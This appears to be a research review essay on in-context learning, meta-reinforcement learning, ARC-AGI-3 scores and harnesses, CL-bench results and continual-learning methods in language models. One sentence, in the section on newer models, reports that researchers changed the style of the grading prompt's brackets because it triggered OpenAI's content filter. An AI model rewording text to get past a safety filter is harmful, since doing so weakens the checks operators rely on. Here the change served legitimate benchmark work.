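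In-context learning can directly improve later generalisation in at least one way, by producing better training data. This depends on a difference between in-context learning and fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on the sentence "B's mother is A" often can't say who A's son is, but it can usually answer if the sentence is in its prompt.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two ways of learning in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used invented facts, so the model couldn't already know the answers. Some described fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington", the director of a film that doesn't exist. The model learned descriptions that began with the name, then had to pick the name that matched a description. It was nearly always right when the whole dataset was in the prompt, but almost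 always wrong after fine-tuning on the same data, because it then chose names that had appeared as answers in training.

In-context learning had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning when the facts compared nonsense creatures ("femp are more dangerous than glon"). Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also lowered in-context learning's accuracy, so long prompts full of unfamiliar words may be hard for models to use. The advantage was also smaller in a larger dataset, where the invented facts formed a connected system of 110 categories, like a family tree of animals and objects. With fine-tuning alone, the model answered reversed questions better than chance, perhaps because it could infer the answers from related facts. In-context learning still did better overall, but it hardly helped with categories the model had only one fact about.

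The results also varied with model size. In the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning beat in-context learning on some questions, including those that required combining two statements, so in-context learning does not generalise better in every model.

Lampinen and colleagues then used in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. They put the training documents in a prompt and asked a model to write out what followed from them, including reversed statements and links between documents. They then fine-tuned a model on the original data plus this new text. On the celebrity questions, the fine-tuned model did about as well as one with the facts in its prompt. On several other tests it did better than in-context learning, although generating the added text took extra computing power.

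Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models. Other researchers had already found that several models fail on reversed facts after fine-tuning but succeed when the facts are in context. Lampinen's team also describes related methods that use a model's own deductions to improve training, so the benefit is less likely to be specific to Gemini.

This gives in-context learning a causal role that a correlation between checkpoints can't establish. A model that draws better conclusions from its context can write better training text, and the next round of training can store those conclusions in the weights. The two kinds of learning don't need to share a mechanism for this to work. But the added text only spelled out what the original documents already implied. To learn a new branch of mathematics this way, a model would first have to draw correct conclusions from material it didn't yet understand,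 and Byrnes thinks a model with fixed weights can't do that.

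## Can reinforcement learning turn it into a general learner?

In ordinary language models, in-context learning is a by-product of training to predict text. Developers can also train for it directly with reinforcement learning. They give an agent (a model that takes actions and sees what happens) several attempts at each of many tasks, keep a record of earlier attempts in its context, and reward it for its combined results across all attempts.

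Suppose each task has a prize in one of ten boxes, and the agent opens one box per attempt for ten attempts. The prize stays in the same box throughout a task but moves for the next task, so the weights can't store its location. On average, an agent that opens boxes at random finds the prize once in ten attempts, while an agent that tries a new box each time until it finds the prize, then reopens that box, finds it 5.5 times. Training on thousands of such tasks favours weights that make the agent explore first and then use what it found.

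In symbols, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M}\left[\sum_{e=1}^{K}\sum_{t} r_{e,t}\right], \qquad a_{e,t}\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_{e,t})$$

Here $M$ is a task drawn at random, $K$ is the number of attempts, and $r_{e,t}$ is the reward at step $t$ of attempt $e$. The agent's policy $\pi_\theta$ chooses each action $a_{e,t}$ using $h_{e,t}$, the record of all the agent's observations, actions and rewards since its first attempt. The agent keeps this record when the task resets between attempts.

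Researchers call this training meta-reinforcement learning. In-context reinforcement learning is what the trained agent then does with fixed weights. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) traces the research to two papers from 2016, and credits the term "in-context reinforcement learning" to a DeepMind project that produced such an agent by imitation instead.

### Copying a learner from its records

In that project, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer on records of another system learning. The method has three steps:

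1. Run an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks, and save everything it observes, does and earns, from its first random moves to skilled play.
2. Train a transformer to predict each action in these records from the history before it, using stretches long enough to cover several attempts.
3. Fix the weights and give the transformer a new task with an empty context. It chooses its own actions, and the results fill the context.

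The second step minimises the usual prediction error,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

where $n$ numbers the records and $o_t$ is the current observation. Because the play in each record keeps improving, a good prediction requires the transformer to work out how well the player has done so far and what slightly better play would look like.

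Predicting expert play doesn't require a transformer to model how an agent improves. Laskin and colleagues compared a transformer trained only on expert play with one trained on records of agents learning, and the expert-trained model failed to learn in most of their tasks. When they filled both models' contexts with another agent's mediocre play, the expert-trained model stayed roughly at that level, while the other improved until its performance was near the best possible.

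The table gives the main results. RL² is an earlier method that trains directly on reward over several attempts, and the researchers used it as a rough upper bound.

| Task | What the agent has to find out | Result of algorithm distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten slot machines, 100 pulls | Which machine pays best | Nearly as good as the algorithm it copied, even when the good machines moved from mostly odd to mostly even positions |
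| Dark Room, a 9-by-9 grid | Which of 81 squares is the goal | Matched RL² |
| Dark Key-to-Door, the same grid | Where an invisible key and door are, out of 6,561 combinations | Near the best possible, after training on fewer than 2,000 combinations |
| Watermaze, a 3D maze seen through images | Where a hidden platform is | Within 13% of RL² |

In a test of different context lengths, the transformer needed a context covering two to four attempts to learn nearly as well as possible. It also needed less experience to learn than the algorithms it had copied. Those algorithms had pooled the experience of many parallel copies, but each record followed only one copy, so the algorithms appeared to learn from less experience than they had used. Keeping only every tenth attempt from the record of a single copy had a similar effect. A model can therefore learn to improve faster than the algorithm it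 copies if its training data shows that algorithm's progress sped up.

The Watermaze records came from a deep Q network, the kind of learner that Byrnes thinks a fixed-weight transformer can't imitate over millions of steps. The result doesn't contradict him, because the transformer had less to learn. The deep Q network started with random weights and had to learn to interpret images and move around. The transformer already had those skills in its weights when it was tested and only had to find the platform. In Dark Room, identifying the goal takes $\log_2 81$, or about 6.3, bits, and identifying both the key and the door takes about 12.7. Laskin and colleagues said the method's main limitation was that, in most tasks of interest, attempts are too long for several to fit in the context.

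### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

Another DeepMind team, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), used the direct method on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. They trained an agent called AdA in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Each task has a goal and its own rules about objects. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. Some or all of these rules may be hidden, so the agent has to discover them by experiment. AdA had between one and six attempts at each training task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and kept its memory from one attempt to the next.

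In one test task, Wrong Pair Disappears, objects vanish if they are combined incorrectly. At first, AdA tried different pairs until it found the right one or reached a dead end. In later attempts it went straight to the right objects and combined them more efficiently. After eight attempts it did almost as well as a version whose weights had been trained further on the test tasks.

On 1,000 new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks, extra attempts raised AdA's score in more than 80% of cases. The team also designed 30 tasks by hand and gave them to both AdA and human players. AdA's median score improved about as quickly as the players', although the players reported lag that may have held them back.

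The ability also grew smoothly. Larger models did better, and the benefit of size was greatest when AdA had many attempts, so size improved learning more than first attempts. A longer memory had the same effect, and increasing the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also helped, especially in the larger model. These results are some of the most direct evidence for the steady-growth view because they separate improvement from experience from initial skill. But size alone wasn't enough. A model with 265 million transformer weights did worse than one with 23 million unless it first imitated a smaller trained agent, and agents learned much less when the team chose training tasks at random rather than at the edge of the agents' ability.

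AdA stopped improving at, or a little beyond, the number of attempts it had practised on in training. An agent trained on up to six attempts didn't keep improving past the thirteenth. Training on up to 24 attempts, with a longer memory, let it keep improving for more than half an hour. Lengthening the memory without training on more attempts made no difference. If language models behave the same way, a context window large enough for six months of work would be of limited use to a model that had only practised learning for an hour.

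AdA also failed at a few tasks that people could do. In one, Spacer Tool, the player has to use one object to move another, which almost never happens in XLand's training tasks. Showing AdA human demonstrations sometimes helped a great deal but couldn't make up for what the training tasks lacked. So the learning procedure worked on new combinations of familiar rules, but not always on a new kind of action.

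### The bet on language models

A language model starts with far more knowledge than AdA did, which might widen the range of things it can learn by trial and error. *Reward Is Enough* notes that most earlier work used small models trained from scratch for games or robotics. When some researchers tried language models on slot-machine problems, the models often needed special help and still did worse than standard algorithms. But the paper argues that language models can do reinforcement learning in context.

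*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) extends training over several attempts to language models. The model attempts the same task repeatedly with the full transcript in its context, and its score is its regret, the reward it misses compared with playing perfectly from the start. In the example with ten boxes, perfect play earns ten prizes, so the regret is 9 for the random agent and 4.5 for the one that remembers. Regret separates learning from skill because an agent that repeats its mistakes adds the same regret in every attempt, while the total regret of an agent that learns levels off.

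AI companies are betting on a broader version of this, in which practice on enough checkable tasks teaches a model to learn quickly within a session, even on tasks unlike those it practised. Patel questions this bet. Evidence from small models is mixed. Goddard and colleagues trained transformers on varied regression problems, and the models could solve problems well outside the training range. But AdA couldn't use a tool if its training hadn't included any.

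In spring 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) took a pessimistic view of whether reinforcement learning could produce a general learner. It argued that reasoning models could automate work only in fields that their training covered well and where answers could be checked exactly. On this view, companies would have to pay for progress one field at a time. The foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, had built a test that requires as little knowledge of specific fields as possible.

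### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win, and the model's prompt is little more than an instruction to play a game and win. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, only ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue goals. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier, so the score depends heavily on learning during play.

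For each level that a model completes, the score is essentially

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the number of actions a good human player needed and $a$ is the number the model used. Using twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and five times as many earns 4%. Later levels count for more.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it on first sight. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

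When the foundation released the test in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on its semi-private set of 55 games, at 0.50% according to figures the foundation revised in April. Progress was slow at first and then very fast. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% on July 24. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* put the record at 62.7% on the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models, and at 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness.

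Squaring exaggerates part of this rise, since a model that cut its actions from five times a person's to twice a person's would raise its score from 4% to 25%. But ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Most of the later rise must therefore come from models understanding more games, which makes it the best public example so far of a rapid gain in learning from experience. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. But the rise doesn't show that the cause was a learner that had begun to improve itself, as the threshold view requires.

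With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Before the release, ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even when they won. The run cost \$17,332, or about \$315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about \$13 per game attempted. The score counts only moves in the game, not the model's thinking between them.

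### What the harness keeps

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model sees at each turn. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and it replaces older material with a summary when the history grows too long, which is called compaction.

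In July, OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

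ARC Prize tested Astra both ways at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The weights are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from what stays in the context. Astra learns a game from its record of moves, its reasoning about them and its summaries, and it learns much less when the harness discards some of this. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter with no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness with maximum effort.

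The bottom row also suggests that preserving private reasoning explains only part of the adapter's benefit. With effort set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter added more than 60 points. Much of that gain presumably comes from better handling of a long history. On the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, possibly because a model without private reasoning has to reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

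Astra's notes alone were good enough to preserve much of this learning. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. This is some evidence against the idea that a model gains little from its own notes because it reads them afresh each time. But the rules it had to record involved familiar ideas such as moving, rotating and blocking, whereas Byrnes's argument concerns long chains of unfamiliar concepts.

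Other harnesses put some of the learning outside the model. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses after seeing three of the public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers had worked out a useful strategy and built it into the harness, but it didn't transfer. A different harness let Astra run code, and it wrote its own programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it built separate tools for navigation, combat and moving patrols, so part of what it learned was stored in files.

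Chollet objects to harnesses built for the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he accepts general settings available to every customer, provided that companies state the settings and the cost. By that standard, the Provider Adapter result is a fair measure of what Astra can learn. It isn't comparable with older scores from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

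After Astra's release, Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claimed a nearly perfect score for the older Claude Opus 5 using the company's own harness. If the harness contains nothing specific to these games, the model already had most of the ability it needed in July. But the score is self-reported, and ARC Prize warns against treating scores from outside harnesses as progress towards general intelligence.

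### Practice on similar games

A company could also raise its score by training a model on thousands of imitation games. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests, which used coloured-grid puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the puzzles' colours by their correct code numbers even though the prompt never gave the code, so its training data probably included many such puzzles. Companies can generate practice puzzles automatically by having a model invent them, solve them and check the answers, then training on the successful reasoning.

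Claude Opus 5 was the first record-holder to raise this suspicion for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed it after the benchmark's format became public and hasn't explained the gain. The article also describes results from Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Kimi K3 and Anthropic's own Fable 5, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

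ARC Prize tried to make such training less useful. The private games are harder than the 25 public ones and mostly use different mechanics. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. One successful entrant in a games competition run by ARC Prize found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict the official score, which is some evidence that the approach worked. Memorising the public games therefore can't explain Astra's result, but practice on a much wider range of invented games could still have contributed.

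Even with such practice, Astra could still have learned something during the test. AdA trained on a pool of billions of games, and it still had to discover the rules of each new one. If OpenAI or Anthropic trained a language model in a similar way, it would become a very good learner of puzzle games, as the companies expect for tasks close to the training. The harder part of their bet is that the skill will carry over to other kinds of work. Opus 5's weaker result on an unfamiliar combination of rules is a reason to doubt that it will carry over even between puzzle games.

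ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and it describes the games as a narrow format with fixed goals and rules that always work the same way. A perfect score is therefore very weak evidence of how quickly a model would learn the kinds of work Patel has in mind, which can't be replayed.

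## How much can be learned in a context window, and does it have to reach the weights?

A player can discover the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game by trying things out. Most jobs also require new employees to learn from a lot of reading, including manuals, regulations and records of past cases. A model that could learn from such material within its context window, and keep what it learned, would do much of what people mean by learning on the job.

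### Learning from unfamiliar documents

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, tested how well models learn from documents with CL-bench, a set of 500 contexts whose contents models are unlikely to have seen in training. Experts invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered some, such as scientific definitions, and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. The contexts come with 1,899 tasks, about half of which depend on the answers to earlier ones. Inputs average 10,400 tokens, and the longest is 65,000, so even the longest takes up less than 7% of a million-token window.

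Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. When the researchers removed the contexts from 1,000 of the tasks, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9%, so nearly all of its score came from material in the input. Dou and colleagues call this "context learning" and use "in-context learning" only for picking up patterns from worked examples, but context learning fits the broader definition of in-context learning from the first section.

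| Kind of context | Example | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | The case law of a fictional country | 25.3% | 17.9% |
| Rule systems | A new programming language | 23.7% | 17.3% |
| Procedures | A product manual | 23.8% | 18.5% |
| Data and simulations | Measurements of a moving electron | 18.1% | 11.8% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that models struggle most when they have to work out a law from data instead of applying one stated in the context. But the need to find a pattern can't be the whole difficulty, because scores varied among the tasks that required it. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks with experimental data, which is better than its overall score, but 16.8% of those with observational data. Most models scored below 11% on simulated environments.

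The differences among rule systems matter more for the bounded view. GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of the tasks on laws and regulations, where a model mostly has to find the right provision and apply it. Most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks built on new mathematical systems. Those tasks are the closest thing in CL-bench to Byrnes's linear algebra textbook, and he would expect the low scores. But models might do just as badly under the same grading on mathematics they already know, which CL-bench doesn't test.

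### A correct answer that scored zero

In one task, the context is a table of times and positions for an electron spiralling through a magnetic field, along with instructions on how to present answers. The user asks for the angle at which the electron entered the field, to three significant figures. Dividing the first change in position by the time it took gives a speed of $8.91 \times 10^6$ metres per second along the field and $4.54 \times 10^6$ across it, so

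$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{4.54}{8.91}\right) \approx 27.0^\circ$$

GPT-5.2 gave this answer but failed the task because it left out the units of the positions and the reason for taking the field to lie along one axis. A language model grades each CL-bench answer against a checklist averaging 16.6 items, and the answer has to satisfy every one.

This failure has little to do with learning, because the physics is in ordinary textbooks and only the measurements and the rules for presentation were new. Nobody could find the angle without the measurements, so the 0.9% figure shows that the tasks need their contexts, but not that everything in the contexts is new to the model.

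Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, examined the effect of the strict grading. GPT-5.1, at a medium reasoning setting, passed 76.0% of the checklist items but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. If it had passed each item independently, its chance of solving a task with a checklist of average length would have been

$$0.76^{16.6} \approx 1\%$$

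Short checklists explain part of the difference. The rest must come from the model's misses being concentrated in certain tasks, so that it gets some tasks entirely right and others badly wrong.

Zhong and colleagues describe most of the failures as near misses, but by their own count GPT-5.1 missed exactly one item on only 281 tasks, about a fifth of those it failed. Grading is all-or-nothing, and forgiving one miss per task would raise the model's score considerably, from 22.6% to about 37%. More than 60% of the tasks would still be unsolved.

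A missed item can also be serious. In another CL-bench task, a user wanted a drone to deliver hazardous material urgently and told the model to call a function that skips the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly replied that the drone's manual contains no such function. But its alternative plan left out the airspace permission request that the manual requires, and didn't fill in the drone's number or destination. Dou and colleagues didn't test people, so it is unclear how many of these checklists a careful human reader would complete.

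### Rules the models overlook

To find out what goes wrong, Zhong and colleagues sorted the checklist items by what they test. About 23% concerned the content of the answer, 55% concerned local rules about its form or procedure, and 22% were ambiguous. In their example, a model reads 40,000 tokens of documentation and then has to log anomalies in a stream of events. It may detect that the stream has skipped a reserved number but leave out the exact warning label that the documentation prescribes.

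When GPT-5.1 missed only one item, that item was a local rule three times out of four. A reader could infer only 23% of such rules from the user's request, but could trace 95.5% of them to something in the task or its context. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods, including some that extract the passages most relevant to the request and others that have the model criticise its own work. None beat the plain prompt by more than one point. Better searching may help so little because a search guided by the request tends to miss rules that the request doesn't mention.

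In their own method, the model first lists the rules, then writes an answer, checks it against the list and repairs it. GPT-5.1's score rose from 22.6% to 28.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%. When the lists came from other tasks, the score fell below the plain prompt's, so the extra steps alone don't explain the gain.

The lists covered 94.4% of the local rules on the official checklists, yet GPT-5.1 still failed more than 70% of the tasks. It can evidently find the rules when told to look, but it doesn't apply them all reliably. This is weak evidence that fixed weights limit what a model can understand. The failure looks more like a behaviour that training could change. *Learning to Learn from Context* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes training models on altered versions of public documents, where remembering the original isn't enough.

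### Newer models

As late as October 2026, *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) cited the 28.1% from Zhong and colleagues as the best reported result on CL-bench. Since GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, that figure is weak evidence of how well the current leading models would do. Later results may also be hard to compare. Wu and colleagues found that the official grading prompt triggers OpenAI's content filter in many cases, so they changed the style of its brackets, and they can't guarantee that the grades stay the same.

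Newer models aren't always better at learning from context. GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, more than five points below its predecessor, because it more often lost track of long material and broke constraints stated in the context. One pair of models is limited evidence, but the decline doesn't fit the steady-growth view.

Two related tests cover later models. *CL-bench Life* (April 2026) uses everyday material such as messy group chats and fragmentary records of someone's activities. The best of ten models solved 19.3% of its tasks, and the average was 13.8%. *HANDBOOK.md* (June 2026) tests how well agents follow long instructions while they work, again with all-or-nothing grading. At its release, no model exceeded 25%, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored about 22%. Claude Fable 5 later reached 36.2%.

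That is a large rise for one release, but on a 20-item checklist, improving from 94% to 96% on each item would raise a model's score from 29% to 44%.

### Long inputs

On CL-bench, most models solved 25 to 35% of tasks when the context was under 4,000 tokens and only 5 to 10% when it was over 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longest contexts, solving 16.2% of tasks. Longer contexts probably contain more rules to follow and support harder questions, so length may not be the only cause. But 32,000 tokens is only about 3% of a million-token window. If Amodei is right that longer context is an engineering problem, part of that problem is getting models to make good use of the windows they already have.

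Different lessons in one context can also interfere with each other. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) analyses this mathematically for a simplified form of attention. For example, suppose a prompt contains 100 examples of doubling a number, followed by 100 of multiplying by four, with similar inputs in both sets. The single attention layer described earlier, which adds up past outputs weighted by how well their inputs match the new one, would roughly triple a new number. It would still do so with 10,000 examples of each, because more examples reduce the noise but don't separate the tasks.

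The paper finds that, in general, forgetting persists however long the context becomes, depends on the order of the tasks, and is worse when a later task resembles an earlier one. Full transformers have more ways to keep tasks apart, but the result still suggests that a model given a year of similar but not identical cases in one window may forget some of them.

A model can avoid some of this by editing its context as it works. *Context Language Models* (2026) describes models that decide when to edit their context and what to change. In one test, a Qwen model with 27 billion weights and a 128,000-token context window spent twelve hours on each of ten long tasks. It stopped improving within two hours with an ordinary harness, but kept improving for the full twelve with any of three methods for managing the context. Deciding what to edit takes some ability, and on a different benchmark a 9-billion-weight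 model made no edits in half of its tasks.

### Will longer windows be enough?

Epoch AI reports that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year. At that rate, a window of a million tokens would reach 10 billion in

$$\frac{\ln(10{,}000)}{\ln(30)} \approx 2.7 \text{ years}$$

Epoch AI calculates that 10 billion tokens would hold about eight months of screen images recorded around the clock at two per second. At eight hours of recording a day, they would hold nearly two years. If text is enough to represent the work, about 40 million tokens would hold many months of it, and context windows growing at this rate would reach that size in little over a year. Patel saw hardly any growth for two years, so the forecast depends heavily on which models one counts.

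Epoch AI doesn't think larger context windows alone will solve the problem. It proposes that a model could use idle time to connect new experiences with older ones, making the stored context more useful than a raw log. Companies would also have to digitise much more of what happens at work. Models would need reinforcement learning on very long tasks, which slows research. If each attempt takes weeks, developers wait weeks to find out whether a new method works. They can run experiments in parallel, but they need the results of one set to choose the next. Long histories can also do harm, since models sometimes keep returning to earlier mistakes until users prefer to start a new chat.

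*Prosaic Continual Learning* goes further and argues that long contexts and written notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, partly because updating weights during use works badly. Developers who try it usually either damage the model's older knowledge or have so little useful data that they can make only very small changes.

### Ways to make learning last

Researchers have nevertheless developed several ways to move what a model learns into a lasting store.

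| Method | What goes in | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written notes | The model's own summaries of its work | A text file that later prompts include | Notes take up context and lose whatever is hard to put into words |
| Trained cache | A document, over many rounds of adjustment | A small key-value cache | A model can't hold a separate cache for everything it has read |
| Context distillation | The model's answers with the context in view | The weights | Training on every context would cost too much |
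| Test-time training | The text of the task at hand | The weights, through a few steps of ordinary training | Little data, and a risk of damaging older knowledge |
| Doc-to-LoRA (Sakana AI, 2026) | A document, which a second network reads once | A small set of added weights | One reading leaves no room for repeated adjustment |
| Nested Learning (Google, 2025) | A continuing stream of text | Parts of the network that learn at different speeds | Tests cover only fairly small models |

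Notes are the simplest to use, and ARC-AGI-3 showed how much a good shorthand can preserve. But making them can take a lot of compute. *Ask Before You Answer* reports that one method, which has a model work out skills for each context by practising on it, uses between 2.4 and 3.1 million tokens per task. Almost all of those tokens go into the practice.

Context distillation trains a model to behave without some material as it behaves with it. Take the magazine that reverses its labels. A model with the reversed examples in its prompt labels a thousand new reviews, and a copy then trains to give the same labels with no examples. Write $c$ for the context, $x$ for a new review, $y$ for its label, $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\theta$ for the copy's. Training minimises

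$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(y \mid c, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the copy's predictions are from the original's. If the original misreads its context, the copy will learn the misreading. In-context learning therefore sets the quality of what reaches the weights, at least in the first round. Fine-tuning on a model's own deductions, the method that improved Gemini's answers about invented celebrities, depends on it in the same way.

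Test-time training skips this teacher and adjusts the weights directly on the text of the task, before or while the model answers. Doc-to-LoRA skips the training run for each document. Its developers train a second network in advance, and this network reads a document and writes out an addition to the main model's weights. The addition takes the form

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $W$ is a matrix of the original weights and $B$ and $A$ are much thinner matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a thickness of 8, that means about 65,000 new numbers instead of 16.8 million. Producing them in one pass is fast, but a single pass can't supply the long series of dependent adjustments that Byrnes considers necessary, even though its output happens to be weights.

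Nested Learning, the idea behind the Hope design that learned two rare languages one after the other, is meant to remove the sharp division between context and weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives a biological reason to think this approach may work. Connections in the brain change over anything from milliseconds to a lifetime, with no hard boundary between short-term and long-term learning.

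### How much the weights forget

Researchers have known for decades that training a neural network on a new task can make it forget an older one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that this problem is smaller in large, well-trained models. Companies already train language models in several very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the last. Earlier knowledge also often survives inside a network that has stopped using it, and retraining the final layers can make it usable again.

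Recent measurements partly agree. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) wrote facts into models one after another, with each update starting from the weights the previous one had left. When a model no longer gave a fact it had learned, the fact sometimes remained more probable than it had been before the model learned it.

Recoverable knowledge is of limited use if the model can't produce it when someone asks. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) wrote four batches of 500 facts into a model whose weights could move only within narrow limits. After the other three batches, the model kept 31% of its recall of the first. Each update had about 82.5% as much room as the one before, so the total over any number of updates is at most

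$$1 + 0.825 + 0.825^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.825} \approx 5.7$$

times the first update, with 90% of that gone after twelve. The narrow limits make this an unusually tight case, and the paper notes that the figure assumes no consolidation of what the model has stored. An employee who learned something new every week would still use up twelve updates in three months.

Besides avoiding forgetting, a model that learns continually has to build on what it already knows. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better as a result. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes this cumulative learning as the weakest point of current models, and says it isn't clear whether notes, caches and distillation would fix it. The feedback in the threshold view depends on this ability.

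### Does in-context learning protect older knowledge?

If in-context learning reduced forgetting, it would be a precursor of continual learning in a strong sense, because it would help cause the later ability. Stephanie Chan presented tests of this idea in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Chan hypothesises that a model that learns well from context can identify its current task more accurately, so training can direct each change to the weights that the task uses.

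A simple version gives each task its own weights and divides every update among them according to the probability the model assigns to each task. If the model assigns a 50% probability to a batch of contracts being film reviews, half of the update goes to the weights for reviews. If it assigns 1%, only 1% does. Real models share most of their weights between tasks, so the separation would be less clean.

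The talk's title claims that the effect exists, but its abstract gives no figures, and the effect's importance depends on its size. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) reports a related small-scale result from comparing eight methods of learning to recognise handwritten digits in stages. Networks with no signal about which stage they were in forgot a great deal, while those whose weights depended strongly on such a signal forgot nothing. This result makes Chan's mechanism more plausible but doesn't test it, because the experiment's design supplied the signal, whereas her hypothesis requires a model to infer it from context.

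### Douglas's prediction for 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. By early October, whether he was right depended on how continual learning was defined. Epoch AI defines it as any lasting ability to act on new information, including information that stays in the context. By that definition, there was real progress in 2026, with agents that keep improving for twelve hours and models that learn unfamiliar games from their own notes.

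Patel wants what a model learns at work to change its weights, and by that standard the prediction looks unlikely to come true by December. Studies from July and August were still measuring how quickly a few batches of facts displace one another. None of the results described here comes from a leading model that works at a job for months, stores the experience in its weights and then outperforms a fresh copy. Companies may also have reasons to hold back a method that works. Chan points out that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI systems assume a single model that doesn't change, so a company that tested a model in March and let it keep learning would have to decide how far the results still held in June.

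## Which observations would tell the trajectories apart?

Past scores can't settle the matter alone, because curves with very different futures can look alike for several generations of models. Suppose researchers count how many invented rules a model can work out from one long prompt. On one curve, the count doubles with every generation. On another, it heads for a ceiling of 30:

$$y_g = \frac{30}{1 + 14 \times 2.2^{-g}}$$

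Here $g$ is the number of generations since the first. The table adds a similar curve with a ceiling of 100.

| Generation | Doubling | Ceiling of 30 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Third | 8 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Fourth | 16 | 13.0 | 15.0 |
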